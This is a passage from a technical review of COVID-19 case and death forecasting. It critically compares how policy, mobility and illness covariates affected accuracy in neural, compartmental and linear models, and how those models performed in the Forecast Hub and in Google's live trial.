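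Qian and colleagues tried to estimate policy effects by pooling data from 170 countries. For example, Sweden's experience could inform an estimate for Norway under looser rules. This works only if similar countries chose different rules for reasons unrelated to their outbreaks. The pooled model had a smaller error than a version trained only on US data in five of six forecasts of US deaths. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of policy data, because pooling also gave the model many more death curves to learn from.

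### An LSTM that cannot learn the wrong sign

Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020), in *From Prediction to Prescription*, built the direction of the policy effect into an LSTM. Their target was the daily growth factor $G_n$, the seven-day average of new cases on day $n$ divided by the average on the day before, adjusted for the share of people already infected. One LSTM processes the growth factors of the past 21 days, and a second processes the levels of eight restrictions over the same days, $A_n$. The forecast combines the two:

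$$\hat G_n = \big(1 - g(A_n)\big)\; h\big(G_{n-21}, \dots, G_{n-1}\big)$$

The policy branch $g$ returns a number between 0 and 1, and the case branch $h$ returns a non-negative number. If $h$ is 1.10 and $g$ is 0.15, the forecast is 0.935, so cases fall by 6.5% a day. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as input and needs a schedule of future restrictions.

After every training step, Miikkulainen and colleagues replaced each weight in the policy branch with its absolute value, except for one constant in the last layer. The policy levels are never negative, so everything inside this LSTM stays at or above zero. Raising a restriction can then only raise the gates, the candidate, the cell and $g$, so a stricter policy can never increase the forecast growth factor.

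The constraint fixes the sign of the effect but not its size. If strict rules coincide with more cases in the training data, the branch may fit the data best by learning a policy effect of zero.

Keeping the branches apart creates another problem. Suppose two countries have both had stable cases for three weeks, one under strict rules with $g = 0.2$ and the other with no rules and $g = 0$. The case branch gets the same input for both, so it returns the same number, say 1.1. The model then forecasts growth factors of 0.88 and 1.10, even though nothing has changed in either country. This happens because past growth factors already include the effect of past restrictions, but the case branch doesn't receive those restrictions as input. An LSTM that received both series together could learn to avoid this. Zehtabian and colleagues built one with 64 units that took 12 policies and the recent change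 in infections as joint inputs, but it had no constraint on the sign.

Miikkulainen and colleagues trained their model on data up to 6 May 2020 and forecast the following 14 days in the 20 countries with the most cases. They averaged each model's results over ten training runs.

| Model | Average error in a country's 14-day total | Error in next day's growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Two-branch LSTM | 42% | 0.510 |
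| Linear regression | 64% | 0.902 |
| Support vector regression | 71% | 0.520 |
| Random forest | 95% | 0.512 |
| Feed-forward network | 247% | 0.769 |

The LSTM was no better than a random forest at forecasting the next day, but its error over two weeks was less than half the random forest's. This advantage may come mostly from the LSTM's forecasts staying stable when it uses its own earlier predictions as input. The test covers only one two-week period, and it cannot show whether the policy data improved accuracy because it did not include a version of the model without the policy branch.

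Miikkulainen and colleagues call the predictions surprisingly accurate but did not include a persistence baseline. A forecast that repeated the previous fortnight's total would have had an error below 42% in any country where the total fell by less than 30% or rose by less than 72%.

They then used the LSTM to evaluate hypothetical policies. A second network proposed restrictions, the LSTM forecast the resulting cases, and an evolutionary search kept the proposals that best balanced few cases against few restrictions. In this analysis, school and workplace closures were the most important measures. That ranking depends on what the policy branch learned from the first months of the pandemic, when many governments imposed several restrictions within days of each other, which makes their separate effects hard to distinguish.

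The model later served as a reference in the XPRIZE contest, where Zehtabian and colleagues' team ranked as high as fifth of 336. Eleven months later, they re-examined it and three other models. They found that cultural data, compartmental models and newer architectures could improve short-term forecasts, but that accuracy over several months was "still very low".

### Policy, mobility or both over 35 days

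Two studies by the same team compared policy and mobility data directly, though neither used a recurrent network. *A hypothesis-free bridging of disease dynamics and non-pharmaceutical policies* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) forecast daily US cases for 35 days with a compartmental model that took its transmission rate from gradient boosting, the tree-based method behind XGBoost. *From policy to prediction* (2022) added vaccination.

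The policy-only versions used 13 or 14 Oxford indicators, averaged across US states and weighted by population. The mobility-only versions used Google's six mobility categories. The combined versions used all six categories and only the policies that the team thought would not affect movement: testing, contact tracing, face coverings and, in the second study, vaccine availability.

| Test period | Score | Policy only | Mobility only | Mobility and some policies |
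|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2020 | Mean percentage error | 26.6% | 36.2% | 25.7% |
| | MAE, daily cases | 24,180 | 26,189 | 20,408 |
| November 2020 to April 2021 | Mean percentage error | 34.4% | 45.2% | 21.1% |
| | MAE, daily cases | 42,734 | 42,792 | 26,918 |

Adding data on the extra policies to mobility data cut the mean absolute error by 22% in the first study and 37% in the second. This makes sense because mobility data do not reflect mask use or testing.

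It is less certain that policy data improve forecasts more than mobility data do. In the second study, the policy model had a much lower percentage error than the mobility model, but its MAE was no lower. The mobility model did worst in February and March 2021, when cases were low and a given miss produced a large percentage error. The policy model made its biggest misses in January, when cases were high.

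The best inputs also changed from one forecast to the next. Of the 15 forecasts in the second study, the combined model had the lowest percentage error in six, policy alone in five and mobility alone in four. The forecasts started only a week apart, so they overlap heavily and cover fewer than four separate 35-day periods, compared with between four and five in the first study.

All these forecasts used the actual policies and mobility of the 35 days ahead, so a forecaster working in real time would have done worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that governments often announce policies in advance. This is a fair point for a planned reopening, but much less so for policy over the full 35 days.

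The first study also tuned the gradient boosting settings on the policy-only model's errors over the test periods, then used the same settings for the mobility model. This makes the policy-only errors look too small and puts the mobility model at a disadvantage.

Neither study tested a model without policy or mobility data. The decision trees did not receive past cases or past transmission rates as inputs, so they could predict changes in transmission only from the covariates. This may explain why the policy data did well. National averages of policy measures change slowly, and decision trees cannot extrapolate, so when policies barely changed, the trees would forecast a transmission rate close to the latest one. Holding that rate constant, without any policy data, might have worked about as well.

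Wang, Wang and colleagues also ranked the policies by their influence on the trees. Restrictions on gatherings ranked highest in both studies, with a share of up to 42% in the first. These rankings reflect which inputs the trees used to fit the training data, so they don't show how much less accurate the forecasts would be without those inputs, especially when several restrictions changed together.

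### A policy term that can be removed

SL-BiLEM offers a more direct ablation, though again in a compartmental model. It multiplies a basic transmission rate by three factors:

$$\beta_t = \beta_0\,(1 - \rho_1 s_t)\,(1 - \rho_2 m_t)\,(1 - \rho_3 c_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is policy strictness from 0 to 1, $m_t$ is the intensity of news coverage and $c_t$ is compliance. Each $\rho$ sets the largest reduction its factor can cause. A small feed-forward network estimates compliance from recent cases and policy strictness. The network's weights cannot be negative, so estimated compliance never falls when cases or strictness rise.

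The ablation used data from an Illinois school district with 8,150 students and employees. The policy factor used a language model's ratings of measures in policy documents, such as 0.5 for a mask mandate and 1 for closure, rather than the Oxford index. Removing this factor raised the RMSE by 22%, from 7.1 to about 8.7 cases.

The policy factor helped SL-BiLEM, but this is weak evidence that forecasters need policy data. The district recorded only 383 cases over 47 observations between March and June 2022, and the model's RMSE had a standard deviation of 1.1 across the five test periods. A simpler compartmental model, which lowers transmission whenever cases pass a threshold, did as well without any policy input, with an RMSE of 6.9.

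Wang, Du and colleagues also report that the RMSE was 116% higher without a policy signal than with manually coded policies. They do not explain why this is so much larger than 22%. One possible reason is that the compliance network also uses the policy signal, so withholding it affects two of the three factors.

Another test used a lockdown stricter than any in the training data, with strictness jumping to 0.9 after staying at or below 0.3 in training. SL-BiLEM's error rose by 53%, while the error of a convolutional network with no explicit policy term rose by 1,142%. With the default $\rho_1$ of 0.5, the jump automatically lowers SL-BiLEM's policy factor from 0.85 to 0.55. Some of the robustness therefore comes from the modeller's assumption about how well lockdowns work, and a wrong assumption would make the forecast worse.

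Wang, Du and colleagues tested the model's estimates for what-if questions on simulated epidemics, where they knew the true effect of each policy. The estimates were within 15% of the true effect in all 27 experiments, but changing the basic transmission rate by 20% altered the estimated effect of a policy by up to 114%.

### What it costs not to know the next policy

*Integrating adaptive human behavior* most clearly measures how much advance knowledge of policy improves forecasts. Its model, GABLE, converts the Oxford levels back into text. Each week, a language model receives the current restrictions, the state of the epidemic and the contact diary of one of 650 French people surveyed before the pandemic, and predicts which of that person's contacts would still take place. The remaining contacts determine the rate of transmission between age groups in a compartmental model.

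In the four-week forecasts from autumn 2020, which kept restrictions at their latest level, GABLE had an average weighted interval score (WIS) of 1,298, where lower is better. The same compartmental model scored 2,443 when contacts were estimated from mobility data, also held at their latest level. At one week, GABLE only matched ARIMA (782 against 781), so its lead came from longer horizons.

The comparison does not show that policy data improve forecasts more than mobility data, because GABLE also used school holiday dates and adjusted contacts to the forecast course of the epidemic, while the mobility version did neither. No version of GABLE left out the policy data. The language model's training data may also have included information about the French epidemic. Hiding the country and the exact case numbers raised the WIS by 6%, and naming COVID-19 and the date lowered it by 4%. Such leakage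 would produce changes in these directions, but both changes are small.

The GABLE team then repeated the forecasts with the restrictions France later adopted. The table shows how much this changed forecast admissions in the fourth week, as a percentage of actual admissions. A positive number means the forecast with unchanged restrictions was higher.

| Week of forecast | Change in stringency index over four weeks | Difference in forecast admissions |
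|---|---|---|
| 5 October | +30.7 | +12% |
| 12 October | +33.1 | +120% |
| 19 October | +29.2 | +46% |
| 26 October | +15.6 | +131% |
| 23 November | −13.8 | −31% |

For the other eight forecasts, the difference was 25% or less, and for six of them it was 5% or less. Knowing future policy therefore made little difference in most weeks but a very large difference just before the lockdown. The size of the effect did not depend only on how much the index changed. The index changed by almost the same amount for the 5 and 12 October forecasts, but in the 5 October forecast the lockdown began only in the last of the four weeks, too late to prevent many admissions.

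Forecasters could have avoided some of this error by entering the new restrictions by hand, without having to predict the lockdown. The forecast for the week of 26 October used hospital data up to Sunday 1 November, when France had already been in lockdown for two days. But the policy input to GABLE for the next four weeks still reflected the old restrictions, because they had been in force on most days of the week of 26 October.

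## Tests of covariates in simple statistical models

Tests of simple statistical models give the clearest evidence on whether a covariate improves epidemic forecasts. In the most careful of these tests, data from medical claims, surveys and web searches modestly lowered the error of a linear model. Mobility data seemed to greatly improve some forecasts from early 2020, but in tests on later months they mostly helped little or not at all.

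### What a linear model can show

A linear model fitted twice to the same data gets the same weights, so a difference between versions with different inputs can't come from random initialization. Linear models are also quick to fit. McDonald and colleagues fitted theirs about 130,000 times, once for each combination of 206 forecast dates, 15 horizons, seven quantiles and six sets of inputs. An LSTM can output all the horizons and quantiles at once, but with ten random initializations for each date and set of inputs, it would still need more than 12,000 training runs.

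The drawback is that a linear model adds up its inputs, while behaviour multiplies cases. Suppose a fall in mobility cuts next week's cases by 20%. That means 2 fewer cases in a region that would have had 10, and 20 fewer in a region that would have had 100. The model

$$\hat y_{p,t+1} = a + b\,y_{p,t} + c\,x_{p,t}$$

has to subtract the same number in both. An LSTM could learn the difference, because its gates multiply. A modeller can also get round the problem by forecasting the growth rate of cases instead of their number. Measures of illness suffer less from this problem, since they tend to rise and fall in proportion to cases.

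### Five signs of illness in 306 hospital regions

McDonald and colleagues forecast the seven-day average of new cases per 100,000 people, 7 to 21 days ahead. For each quantile $\tau$ and horizon $H$, their model is

$$\hat q_{\tau}(y_{p,t+H}) = \alpha + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\beta_j\, y_{p,t-7j} + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\gamma_j\, x_{p,t-7j}$$

The version without a covariate leaves out the last sum. All 306 regions share one set of weights, which the modellers refit every day on the latest three weeks of vintage data. Training minimises the quantity that makes up the weighted interval score (WIS), the measure used to score the forecasts.

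The study added five covariates, one at a time. All five measure illness or searches about symptoms, and none measures mobility, so the study shows the value of a second measure of the epidemic, not of data on behaviour.

| Covariate | Source | Effect on case forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of doctor visits with confirmed COVID-19 | insurance claims, Change Healthcare | among the two largest gains at short horizons |
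| Share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms | insurance claims, other companies | among the two largest gains at short horizons |
| Share of people who know someone ill nearby | survey of Facebook users | largest gain at long horizons |
| Searches for loss of smell or taste | Google | moderate gain |
| Share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms | insurance claims, Change Healthcare | almost none |

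Forecasts improved by 2.5–10% in most regions but became much worse in a few. The gains generally shrank at longer horizons, as one would expect from covariates that reveal how many people are ill now, since that information is less useful for predicting later weeks. Even the best versions improved on a forecast that repeated the latest value by only about 20% at short horizons and 10% at three weeks.

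McDonald and colleagues warn that epidemic data violate the assumptions of standard significance tests, but they still ran one that allows for forecast errors that persist over time. Only the survey improved the average WIS significantly at the 5% level ($p = 0.006$), while the other four $p$-values lay between 0.09 and 0.18. When they averaged on a logarithmic scale, which keeps a few very large errors from dominating, four of the five gains were significant. The placebo covariates described earlier brought essentially no improvement, so the gains did not come merely from having more inputs.

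The covariates helped most when cases were flat or falling. All the models, including the one with past cases alone, tended to forecast too low when cases rose and too high when they fell. The covariates corrected the overestimates better than the underestimates, perhaps because they changed further ahead of case counts during declines. When cases rose by at least 25% in a week, only the search data lowered the average error. Hospitals need warning of a rise more than of a fall, so this limits the practical value of the other four covariates. McDonald and colleagues also sorted the forecasts by what cases did later, which a forecaster could not know when deciding whether to use a covariate.

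The result for searches is also the least certain. Google did not publish these data until September 2020, and for the rest of that year it published them at least a week late. McDonald and colleagues used the final values without any delay, arguing that search data need no revision and that Google could have released them sooner. The test therefore shows what search data might have added if forecasters had received them promptly. The data also covered only 105 of the 306 regions on average, and the model received zeros for the rest.

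The two measures of COVID-like symptoms count the same kind of doctor visit, and on final data they improved the forecasts about equally. On vintage data, the Change Healthcare measure did not help but the other did, because Change Healthcare's early figures were revised more as late claims came in. Final data overstated performance most for forecasts one week ahead, and less at longer horizons.

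The weaker of the two measures did well in a second task, predicting whether cases would rise by at least 25% in a week. McDonald and colleagues used logistic regression for this task. Because its output is a probability between 0 and 1, a very inaccurate early figure can cause only a limited error, whereas it can cause an enormous one in a case forecast. The value of a covariate therefore depends on the forecasting task, even when the data and dates are the same.

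Whether covariates help also depends on the size of the area. When McDonald and colleagues repeated the case forecasts for whole states, only the search data improved them at every horizon. They suggest that state counts are less noisy, so a second measurement removes less error. Suppose random errors distort a region's case count by 20% and a state's by 5%, and unforeseeable events add another 20% to the forecast error in both. Averaging the count with an equally noisy second measurement, with independent errors, would lower the total error from 28.3% to 24.5% in the region, but only from 20.6% to 20.3% in the state.

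McDonald and colleagues doubt that more sophisticated models would change their main conclusion that covariates bring clear but modest gains. They tested no neural networks, and they say forecasts might improve with separate weights for each region, several covariates at once, interactions between covariates, and mobility data. The covariates also helped in different places, which suggests that a model with all five might do better than any of the five models they tried.

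### Ten mobility series in US counties

In the doctoral dissertation *Data-Driven Decision-Making for Societal Systems*, Abrar (2026) tested mobility data on a much larger scale, fitting separate models for each US county to cases from 18 March to 30 November 2020, before vaccination began. The ten mobility series came from Apple, Google, SafeGraph and Descartes Labs, which measured how far phones travelled each day.

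One model was a linear regression that forecast cases from a single earlier case count. The other was ARIMAX, a version of the classical ARIMA model that accepts covariates. Abrar trained each model both on a long window that started with the first 70% of the days and on a sliding window of 60 days. The score was the correlation between forecast and actual cases, which is unaffected by errors of scale.

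Adding mobility data raised this correlation in at most 60% of counties, whatever the series, model or horizon. The table shows the share of counties where the correlation rose, averaged over all ten series and both training windows.

| Days ahead | ARIMAX | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 40% |
| 7 | 32% | 42% |
| 14 | 40% | 48% |
| 21 | 44% | 53% |
| 28 | 45% | 54% |

Adding a covariate of random numbers would also raise the correlation in nearly half of all counties by chance. The shares of counties that improved at long horizons therefore don't show that mobility data helped overall, and the shares at short horizons suggest that the data made forecasts worse.

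Abrar also reports that, among the counties that improved, the median gain in correlation was at most 0.1 and the 75th percentile was mostly below 0.3. But any covariate shows a gain among the counties it happened to help. These figures leave out the losses in the other counties, so they don't show the net effect.

Mobility appeared to help more at longer horizons, which may be due to leakage. Abrar describes the models as using mobility from ten days before the day they were forecasting. For a 7-day forecast, those data come from three days before the forecast was made. For a 28-day forecast, they come from 18 days after it was made, so no forecaster could have had them. Another reason is that the models had more room to improve at longer horizons. Without mobility, the median correlation was at least 0.9 one day ahead but close to zero after three or four weeks.

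Abrar recommends linear regression over ARIMAX because mobility improved it in more counties. That does not make regression the better model, since it was weaker without mobility. It used only one earlier case count, which cannot show whether cases are rising or falling, so almost any second series might improve it. ARIMAX can use several past values, so it had less to gain from mobility. A health department should choose the model with the lower final error, even if mobility does not improve that model.

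At short horizons, mobility data helped in fewer counties when the training window was short. One day ahead, it improved forecasts in 16% of counties with 60 days of training data and in 40% with the longer window. Sixty days of seven-day averages contain fewer than nine separate weeks, so the models had little data for estimating the extra weight. Abrar points out that a long history of mobility data also costs more, now that companies no longer provide it for free.

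The choice of mobility series mattered less. Google's workplace data improved results in 54% of counties on average, compared with 38–47% for the other nine series. But Google had complete data for only 990 counties, while some SafeGraph series covered more than 3,000. Abrar found no significant difference in these shares among the other nine series.

Gains were generally smaller in counties with larger Black, Hispanic, older or rural populations, though the pattern varied between series and models. The link with income was less consistent. In several tests, lower income alone was associated with larger gains, but gains were smaller where low income coincided with a large minority or older population. Abrar suspects that phone data under-represent these groups, which would make mobility data least useful in places badly affected by COVID-19.

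The analysis cannot confirm this explanation, although it is plausible. Small rural counties also have few cases and noisy counts, which makes any improvement harder to detect. Abrar included only counties where mobility had helped, and the traits explained little of the variation among them.

Both of Abrar's models also add the effect of mobility instead of multiplying it by current cases. A model of growth rates might have produced better forecasts for some counties.

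### Growth and travel in early 2020

Ilin and colleagues modeled the growth of confirmed cases by regressing the daily change in their logarithm on mobility over the previous 21 days. They forecast total confirmed cases up to ten days ahead during the first months of 2020, with and without mobility data. The table shows the median percentage error, which is positive when the forecast was too high.

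| Places | 5 days, without mobility | 5 days, with mobility | 10 days, without mobility | 10 days, with mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian provinces | +45.8% | −1.7% | +168.0% | +13.3% |
| US counties | +23.8% | +7.0% | +79.5% | +20.8% |
| Chinese cities | +16.8% | +4.2% | +128.8% | +131.1% |
| Countries worldwide | +11.5% | +6.4% | +31.1% | +15.2% |

For Los Angeles on 15 April 2020, for example, the model without mobility data forecast 30,716 cases and the model with mobility data forecast 12,650. The actual number was 10,496.

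These are by far the largest gains from mobility in any of the simple models, but the comparison overstates mobility's value. The only inputs Ilin and colleagues describe that change over time are mobility and the day of the week. Without mobility, their model seems to rely on little except each place's average growth so far. Growth slowed sharply in March and April, so such a model would have forecast too many cases. Overestimating daily growth by ten percentage points produces an error of about 160% after ten days. A model that used the latest week's growth would have reflected the slowdown once it appeared in the case counts.

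The error measure keeps the sign, so forecasts that are too high cancel forecasts that are too low. The −1.7% for Italian provinces means the forecasts were about as often too low as too high, not that a typical forecast missed by 1.7%. Mobility clearly removed a large bias, but the table doesn't show how accurate the individual forecasts were.

Ilin and colleagues also gave the model the mobility observed during the forecast period. This leakage may matter less here than in four-week forecasts because, with the reporting delay described earlier, most of the relevant contacts happened before the forecast period.

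In China, mobility data no longer improved the forecasts by the tenth day. Ilin and colleagues suggest that their model did not account for other factors that reduced transmission there. Mobility can serve as a proxy for masks, distancing and caution as long as they all change together, but a model that relies on this will fail where they do not.

Accounting for travel between places also showed some value early in the pandemic. Srivastava and Prasanna (2020), in *Learning to Forecast and Forecasting to Learn from the COVID-19 Pandemic*, rewrote an infection model as a linear equation in which new cases depend on recent local cases and on cases in places that send travellers. They trained it on data up to 18 March 2020, used the next three days to choose its settings, which were either the same for all places or specific to each, and tested it on the three days after that.

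| Places | Settings | RMSE without travel | RMSE with travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | specific to each state | 166.7 | 147.3 |
| US states | same for all | 186.6 | 207.0 |
| Countries | specific to each country | 348.2 | 248.4 |
| Countries | same for all | 286.8 | 242.6 |

Including travel lowered the RMSE by 12–29% in three of the four comparisons and raised it by 11% in the other. For US states, the average percentage error was higher with travel under both settings, so the improvement in RMSE there came from a few states with many cases. Three days are too few for a firm conclusion, but a benefit is plausible because many places had few cases of their own in mid-March, and arrivals could still change the course of an outbreak. For later dates, Srivastava and Prasanna set travel to zero because they judged its effect negligible under stay-at-home orders.

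### Dutch commuters

Schoot Uiterkamp, Gösgens and colleagues (2022), in *The role of inter-regional mobility in forecasting SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, followed the value of travel data over a longer period. They forecast the number of cases over the next 14 days in each of the 355 Dutch municipalities, from July to December 2020. Their model is compartmental, not linear, but it has few parameters and they could switch mobility off cleanly. The expected number of new infections in municipality $i$ is

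$$\lambda_i = \frac{S_i}{N_i}\left[\beta_{\text{loc}}\, I_i + \beta_{\text{mob}} \sum_{j} \big(M_{ij}+M_{ji}\big)\frac{U_j}{N_j}\right]$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the number of people who commute from $i$ to $j$, $I_i$ is the number of infectious people and $U_j$ is the number of infectious people who have not tested positive. The model assumes that people stop travelling once they test positive. The version without mobility sets $\beta_{\text{mob}}$ to zero and estimates $\beta_{\text{loc}}$ again. The commuting figures combine a pre-pandemic record of where people lived and worked with Google's data on workplace visits.

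Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues compared how well the two versions fitted the data using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A difference of more than 10 counts as strong evidence. The difference generally exceeded 10 in favour of mobility until the partial lockdown of 14 October, and mostly lay between −2.5 and 10 afterwards. Forecasts with mobility were also usually more accurate until early November, but after the restrictions of 4 November the two versions had practically the same MAE.

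Over the whole period, including mobility data lowered the error in 319 of the 355 municipalities. The improvement tended to be larger in municipalities with more incoming commuters per resident (correlation 0.56). This supports the idea that the commuting data contributed real information, because an improvement due only to an extra parameter would not be expected to vary with commuting.

Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues attribute the later loss of value to the restrictions, particularly the strong advice to work from home. Higher infection levels could also explain it. As in the earlier example of two cities, travel matters most where there are few local cases, and many municipalities had few in July and August but not in late autumn. The restrictions and the rise in infections came at about the same time, so these data cannot separate their effects.

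Mobility data also did not help the model predict the effect of new restrictions. Forecasts from 21 October, a week after the partial lockdown began, had unusually large errors. The model used transmission rates from earlier weeks, when people had more contacts, and the commuting data did not correct for this.

### Respiratory viruses in Seattle

In *Impacts of human mobility on the citywide transmission dynamics*, Perofsky, Hansen and colleagues (2024) studied 18 respiratory viruses in Seattle from November 2018 to June 2022. They forecast the reproduction number one week ahead for SARS-CoV-2 and two viruses that often cause colds, rhinovirus and adenovirus. The baseline predicted each virus's reproduction number from its values on the previous 14 days.

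Over the whole study, adding mobility data did not improve on this baseline for any of the three viruses. Weather data and the spread of other viruses did not help either. For SARS-CoV-2 in 2021–2022, however, mobility lowered the RMSE by 13%, while data on vaccination and new variants brought no improvement.

The 13% gain is small in absolute terms because the errors were already small. Over the whole study, the SARS-CoV-2 model with mobility had an RMSE of 0.03. If the error was similar in 2021–2022, mobility reduced the error in the forecast reproduction number by about 0.0045. In the compartmental model described earlier, with an infectious period of five days, a difference of that size would change the number of infected people a week later by about 0.6%.

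The baseline also used better information than a forecaster would have. Perofsky and colleagues estimated the reproduction number for the day people became infected, which depends on cases reported later. In real time, the most recent estimates would have been missing or uncertain. Mobility data might be more useful in that situation because they are available within days.

The study also shows that the link between mobility and transmission varied over time. When a snowstorm closed schools and workplaces in February 2019, visits to schools and restaurants fell, and the reproduction numbers of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) and adenovirus fell by 37–40%. In early 2020, mobility fell after SARS-CoV-2 transmission had been high, which suggests that people were reacting to case counts or restrictions. In some later waves, mobility changed before or at the same time as transmission, but the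 two had no significant link during the Alpha wave of spring 2021.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the models had without the covariate.

| Study | Target and horizon | Period tested | Main input without the covariate | Effect of the covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilin | total cases, 1–10 days | early 2020 | average past growth | very large in Italy and the US |
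| Srivastava and Prasanna | new cases, 3 days | March 2020 | recent local cases | lower RMSE in 3 of 4 tests |
| Abrar, regression | county cases, 1–28 days | May to November 2020 | one case count | 40–54% of counties better |
| Abrar, ARIMAX | county cases, 1–28 days | May to November 2020 | several past values | 17–45% of counties better |
| Schoot Uiterkamp | municipal cases, 14 days | July to December 2020 | recent local transmission | gain until early November |
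| McDonald | regional case rates, 7–21 days | June to December 2020 | three weekly case rates | modest gain, from illness data |
| Perofsky | reproduction number, 7 days | 2018–2022 | 14 daily values | none overall, 13% in 2021–2022 |

Mobility data seemed to help most when the comparison model could hardly detect a change in trend. Abrar's study shows this with two models run on the same counties and dates. The phase of the epidemic also matters, but these tests cannot separate its effect from that of the comparison model's strength. Ilin and colleagues tested mobility data in the months when behaviour changed most and compared it with a weak model. Abrar's forecasts began in mid-May, after the first lockdowns, so they do not contradict the claim that mobility data helped in March and April. Settling that claim would require repeating the forecasts for those months against a model that uses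 recent growth.

The studies also disagree about how the gains change with the forecast horizon. McDonald and colleagues' gains shrank at longer horizons, while Abrar's and Ilin and colleagues' mostly grew. Part of the reason is that doctor visits reflect current infections, while mobility affects infections that have yet to appear. But both studies with growing gains also gave the model mobility data from after the forecast date, which helps more as the horizon lengthens. In a real four-week forecast, which would lack that data, the gain from mobility might well peak after a week or two and then fade.

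Perofsky and colleagues conclude that mobility is most predictive when behaviour changes abruptly and, to a lesser extent, when a wave begins. McDonald and colleagues' covariates helped least when cases were rising. These findings are compatible because a survey about sick neighbours can detect a wave only after it has started, while contacts can rise beforehand. However, Perofsky and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on correlations between mobility and transmission, and their forecasts do not show that mobility data would have given better warning of a new wave than past cases did.

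## Forecasts scored under real-time conditions

Unlike tests on past data, forecasts published in advance are made without knowing how the epidemic will go. The COVID-19 pandemic left a large public archive of such forecasts. Models with mobility, sociodemographic or policy data had no consistent advantage in it, with some ranking near the top and others near the bottom. In the largest audit, models that used mobility data had almost the same average error as models that did not.

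### How the Forecast Hub worked

The University of Massachusetts Amherst created the Forecast Hub in 2020, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used its results in official communications. Teams uploaded forecasts of weekly cases and deaths, one to four weeks ahead, in a standard format. Each death forecast had 23 quantiles, and each case forecast had seven. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) reports that more than 80 models participated. The submissions remained in a public repository, so anyone could later compare them with the observed cases and deaths.

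The Hub also combined the submissions into an ensemble by taking their median, which limits the effect of any one extreme forecast. If five models forecast 80, 90, 100, 120 and 400 deaths, the ensemble forecasts 100, while their average is 158. The ensemble grew from fewer than ten models in April 2020 to 49 that December. According to Lucas and colleagues, it was rarely the most accurate for any one forecast, but on average it beat every individual model at all horizons.

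A team that files its forecast in advance cannot use mobility data from the coming weeks or later corrections to the counts. It also cannot choose its inputs after seeing which ones would have worked, or quietly drop a forecast that went wrong. Live forecasting is also exposed to practical failures that retrospective tests leave out, such as a data source that stops updating.

The Hub's rankings still cannot isolate a covariate's effect on accuracy, because they compare whole models. Teams also did not submit forecasts every week, and some weeks were much harder to forecast than others, so two models can be compared fairly only on dates that both covered.

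### Google's live trial

*A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* describes the best-documented live trial of a model with many covariates. Google published 28-day forecasts for the United States and Japan from a compartmental model whose rates depend on covariates. It planned 56 daily forecasts over the eight weeks ending on 9 January 2021 and retrained the model before each one. Data errors and software bugs prevented 7 of the US forecasts and 12 of the Japanese ones.

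The team also kept changing the model. In December they added data on weather, antibody tests and web searches for symptoms, along with a penalty meant to keep the effects of mobility and restrictions in the expected direction. Each change affected only later forecasts, so the trial was still in real time, but it tested a model that the team kept updating rather than a fixed set of inputs.

The table shows the average percentage error in the national totals over four weeks.

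| Forecast | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| New deaths | 7.1% | 28.8% |
| All deaths to date | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| New cases | 18.6% | 26.7% |
| All cases to date | 9.2% | 9.1% |

As explained earlier, the errors for new deaths and cases are more informative than those for cumulative totals. National totals also hide local errors, because forecasts too high in some states offset those too low in others. For the average US state, the error was 24.2% for new deaths and 37.8% for new cases. Japan was harder to forecast partly because it had few deaths. Over 28 days, 78% of its prefectures recorded fewer than 30 deaths.

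Errors in the live forecasts were only slightly larger than those from earlier retrospective tests of the same model. For cumulative totals, the average percentage error was at most 1.3% above the retrospective figure. This suggests that the retrospective tests had not overstated the model's accuracy by much, although the two sets of forecasts cover different months and cumulative totals make any difference look smaller.

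### How models with extra data ranked

Google's model had a lower MAE for cumulative deaths than 32 of the 33 Hub models in the comparison, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. The supplement to the study's preprint, *A prospective evaluation of AI-enabled epidemiology to forecast COVID-19*, gives each model's errors on nine weekly dates from 15 November 2020 to 10 January 2021. The table averages the four-week MAE per state over those dates for selected models that covered all nine.

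| Forecaster | Approach | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlen-pypm | difference equations, long periods of constant transmission | 261 | 50,300 |
| Google | compartmental, many covariates | 262 | 36,500 |
| Hub ensemble | median of many models | 289 | 25,700 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | infection-rate model with mobility | 294 | 30,000 |
| UMass-MechBayes | compartmental, cases and deaths only | 299 | – |
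| OliverWyman-Navigator | compartmental, distancing and policy | 311 | – |
| LNQ-ens1 | decision trees and neural networks | 317 | 28,200 |
| MOBS-GLEAM | simulation with mobility | 343 | – |
| DeepGLEAM | GLEAM with a neural correction | 357 | – |
| Hub baseline | latest weekly count continues | 421 | 28,600 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | compartmental with mobility | 491 | 48,200 |
| CovidAnalytics-DELPHI | compartmental with policy | 501 | 57,900 |

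These are errors in cumulative totals, but the absolute errors are the same for new deaths and cases, because the earlier counts cancel out.

For deaths, Google's error was 38% below the baseline's and 9% below the ensemble's. Yet Karlen-pypm did just as well by assuming that transmission stays constant for long periods, and its published description mentions no mobility or policy data. Models that used mobility data scored between 262 and 491, and the two models that explicitly represent government action scored 311 and 501. How a team built its model mattered more than whether it had these data.

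For cases, Google's error was 28% higher than the baseline's. Its forecasters blame inconsistent testing and reporting, and they had given deaths more weight in training. Karlen-pypm did even worse on cases, despite its success with deaths. None of the differences in case error between Google's model and the others was statistically significant. The nine dates cover only three separate four-week periods, all in one winter, so small differences in rank mean little.

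DeepGLEAM, the recurrent network described earlier, allows something closer to a controlled comparison because it corrects GLEAM's forecasts using air travel between states. In the live forecasts, its four-week error was 4% higher than GLEAM's. That fits Wu and colleagues' retrospective test, in which the correction helped in the first two weeks but not in the fourth. The live figures do not include one- or two-week forecasts, where the network was most likely to improve on GLEAM.

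Google's largest lead over the ensemble was in hospital admissions. On the six dates that both covered, Google's MAE was 106 per state and the ensemble's was 294. The gap is so wide that the scoring data may partly explain it. Google took its hospital figures from the COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer record, and other teams may have forecast an official count instead.

### DeepCOVID and other part-time entrants

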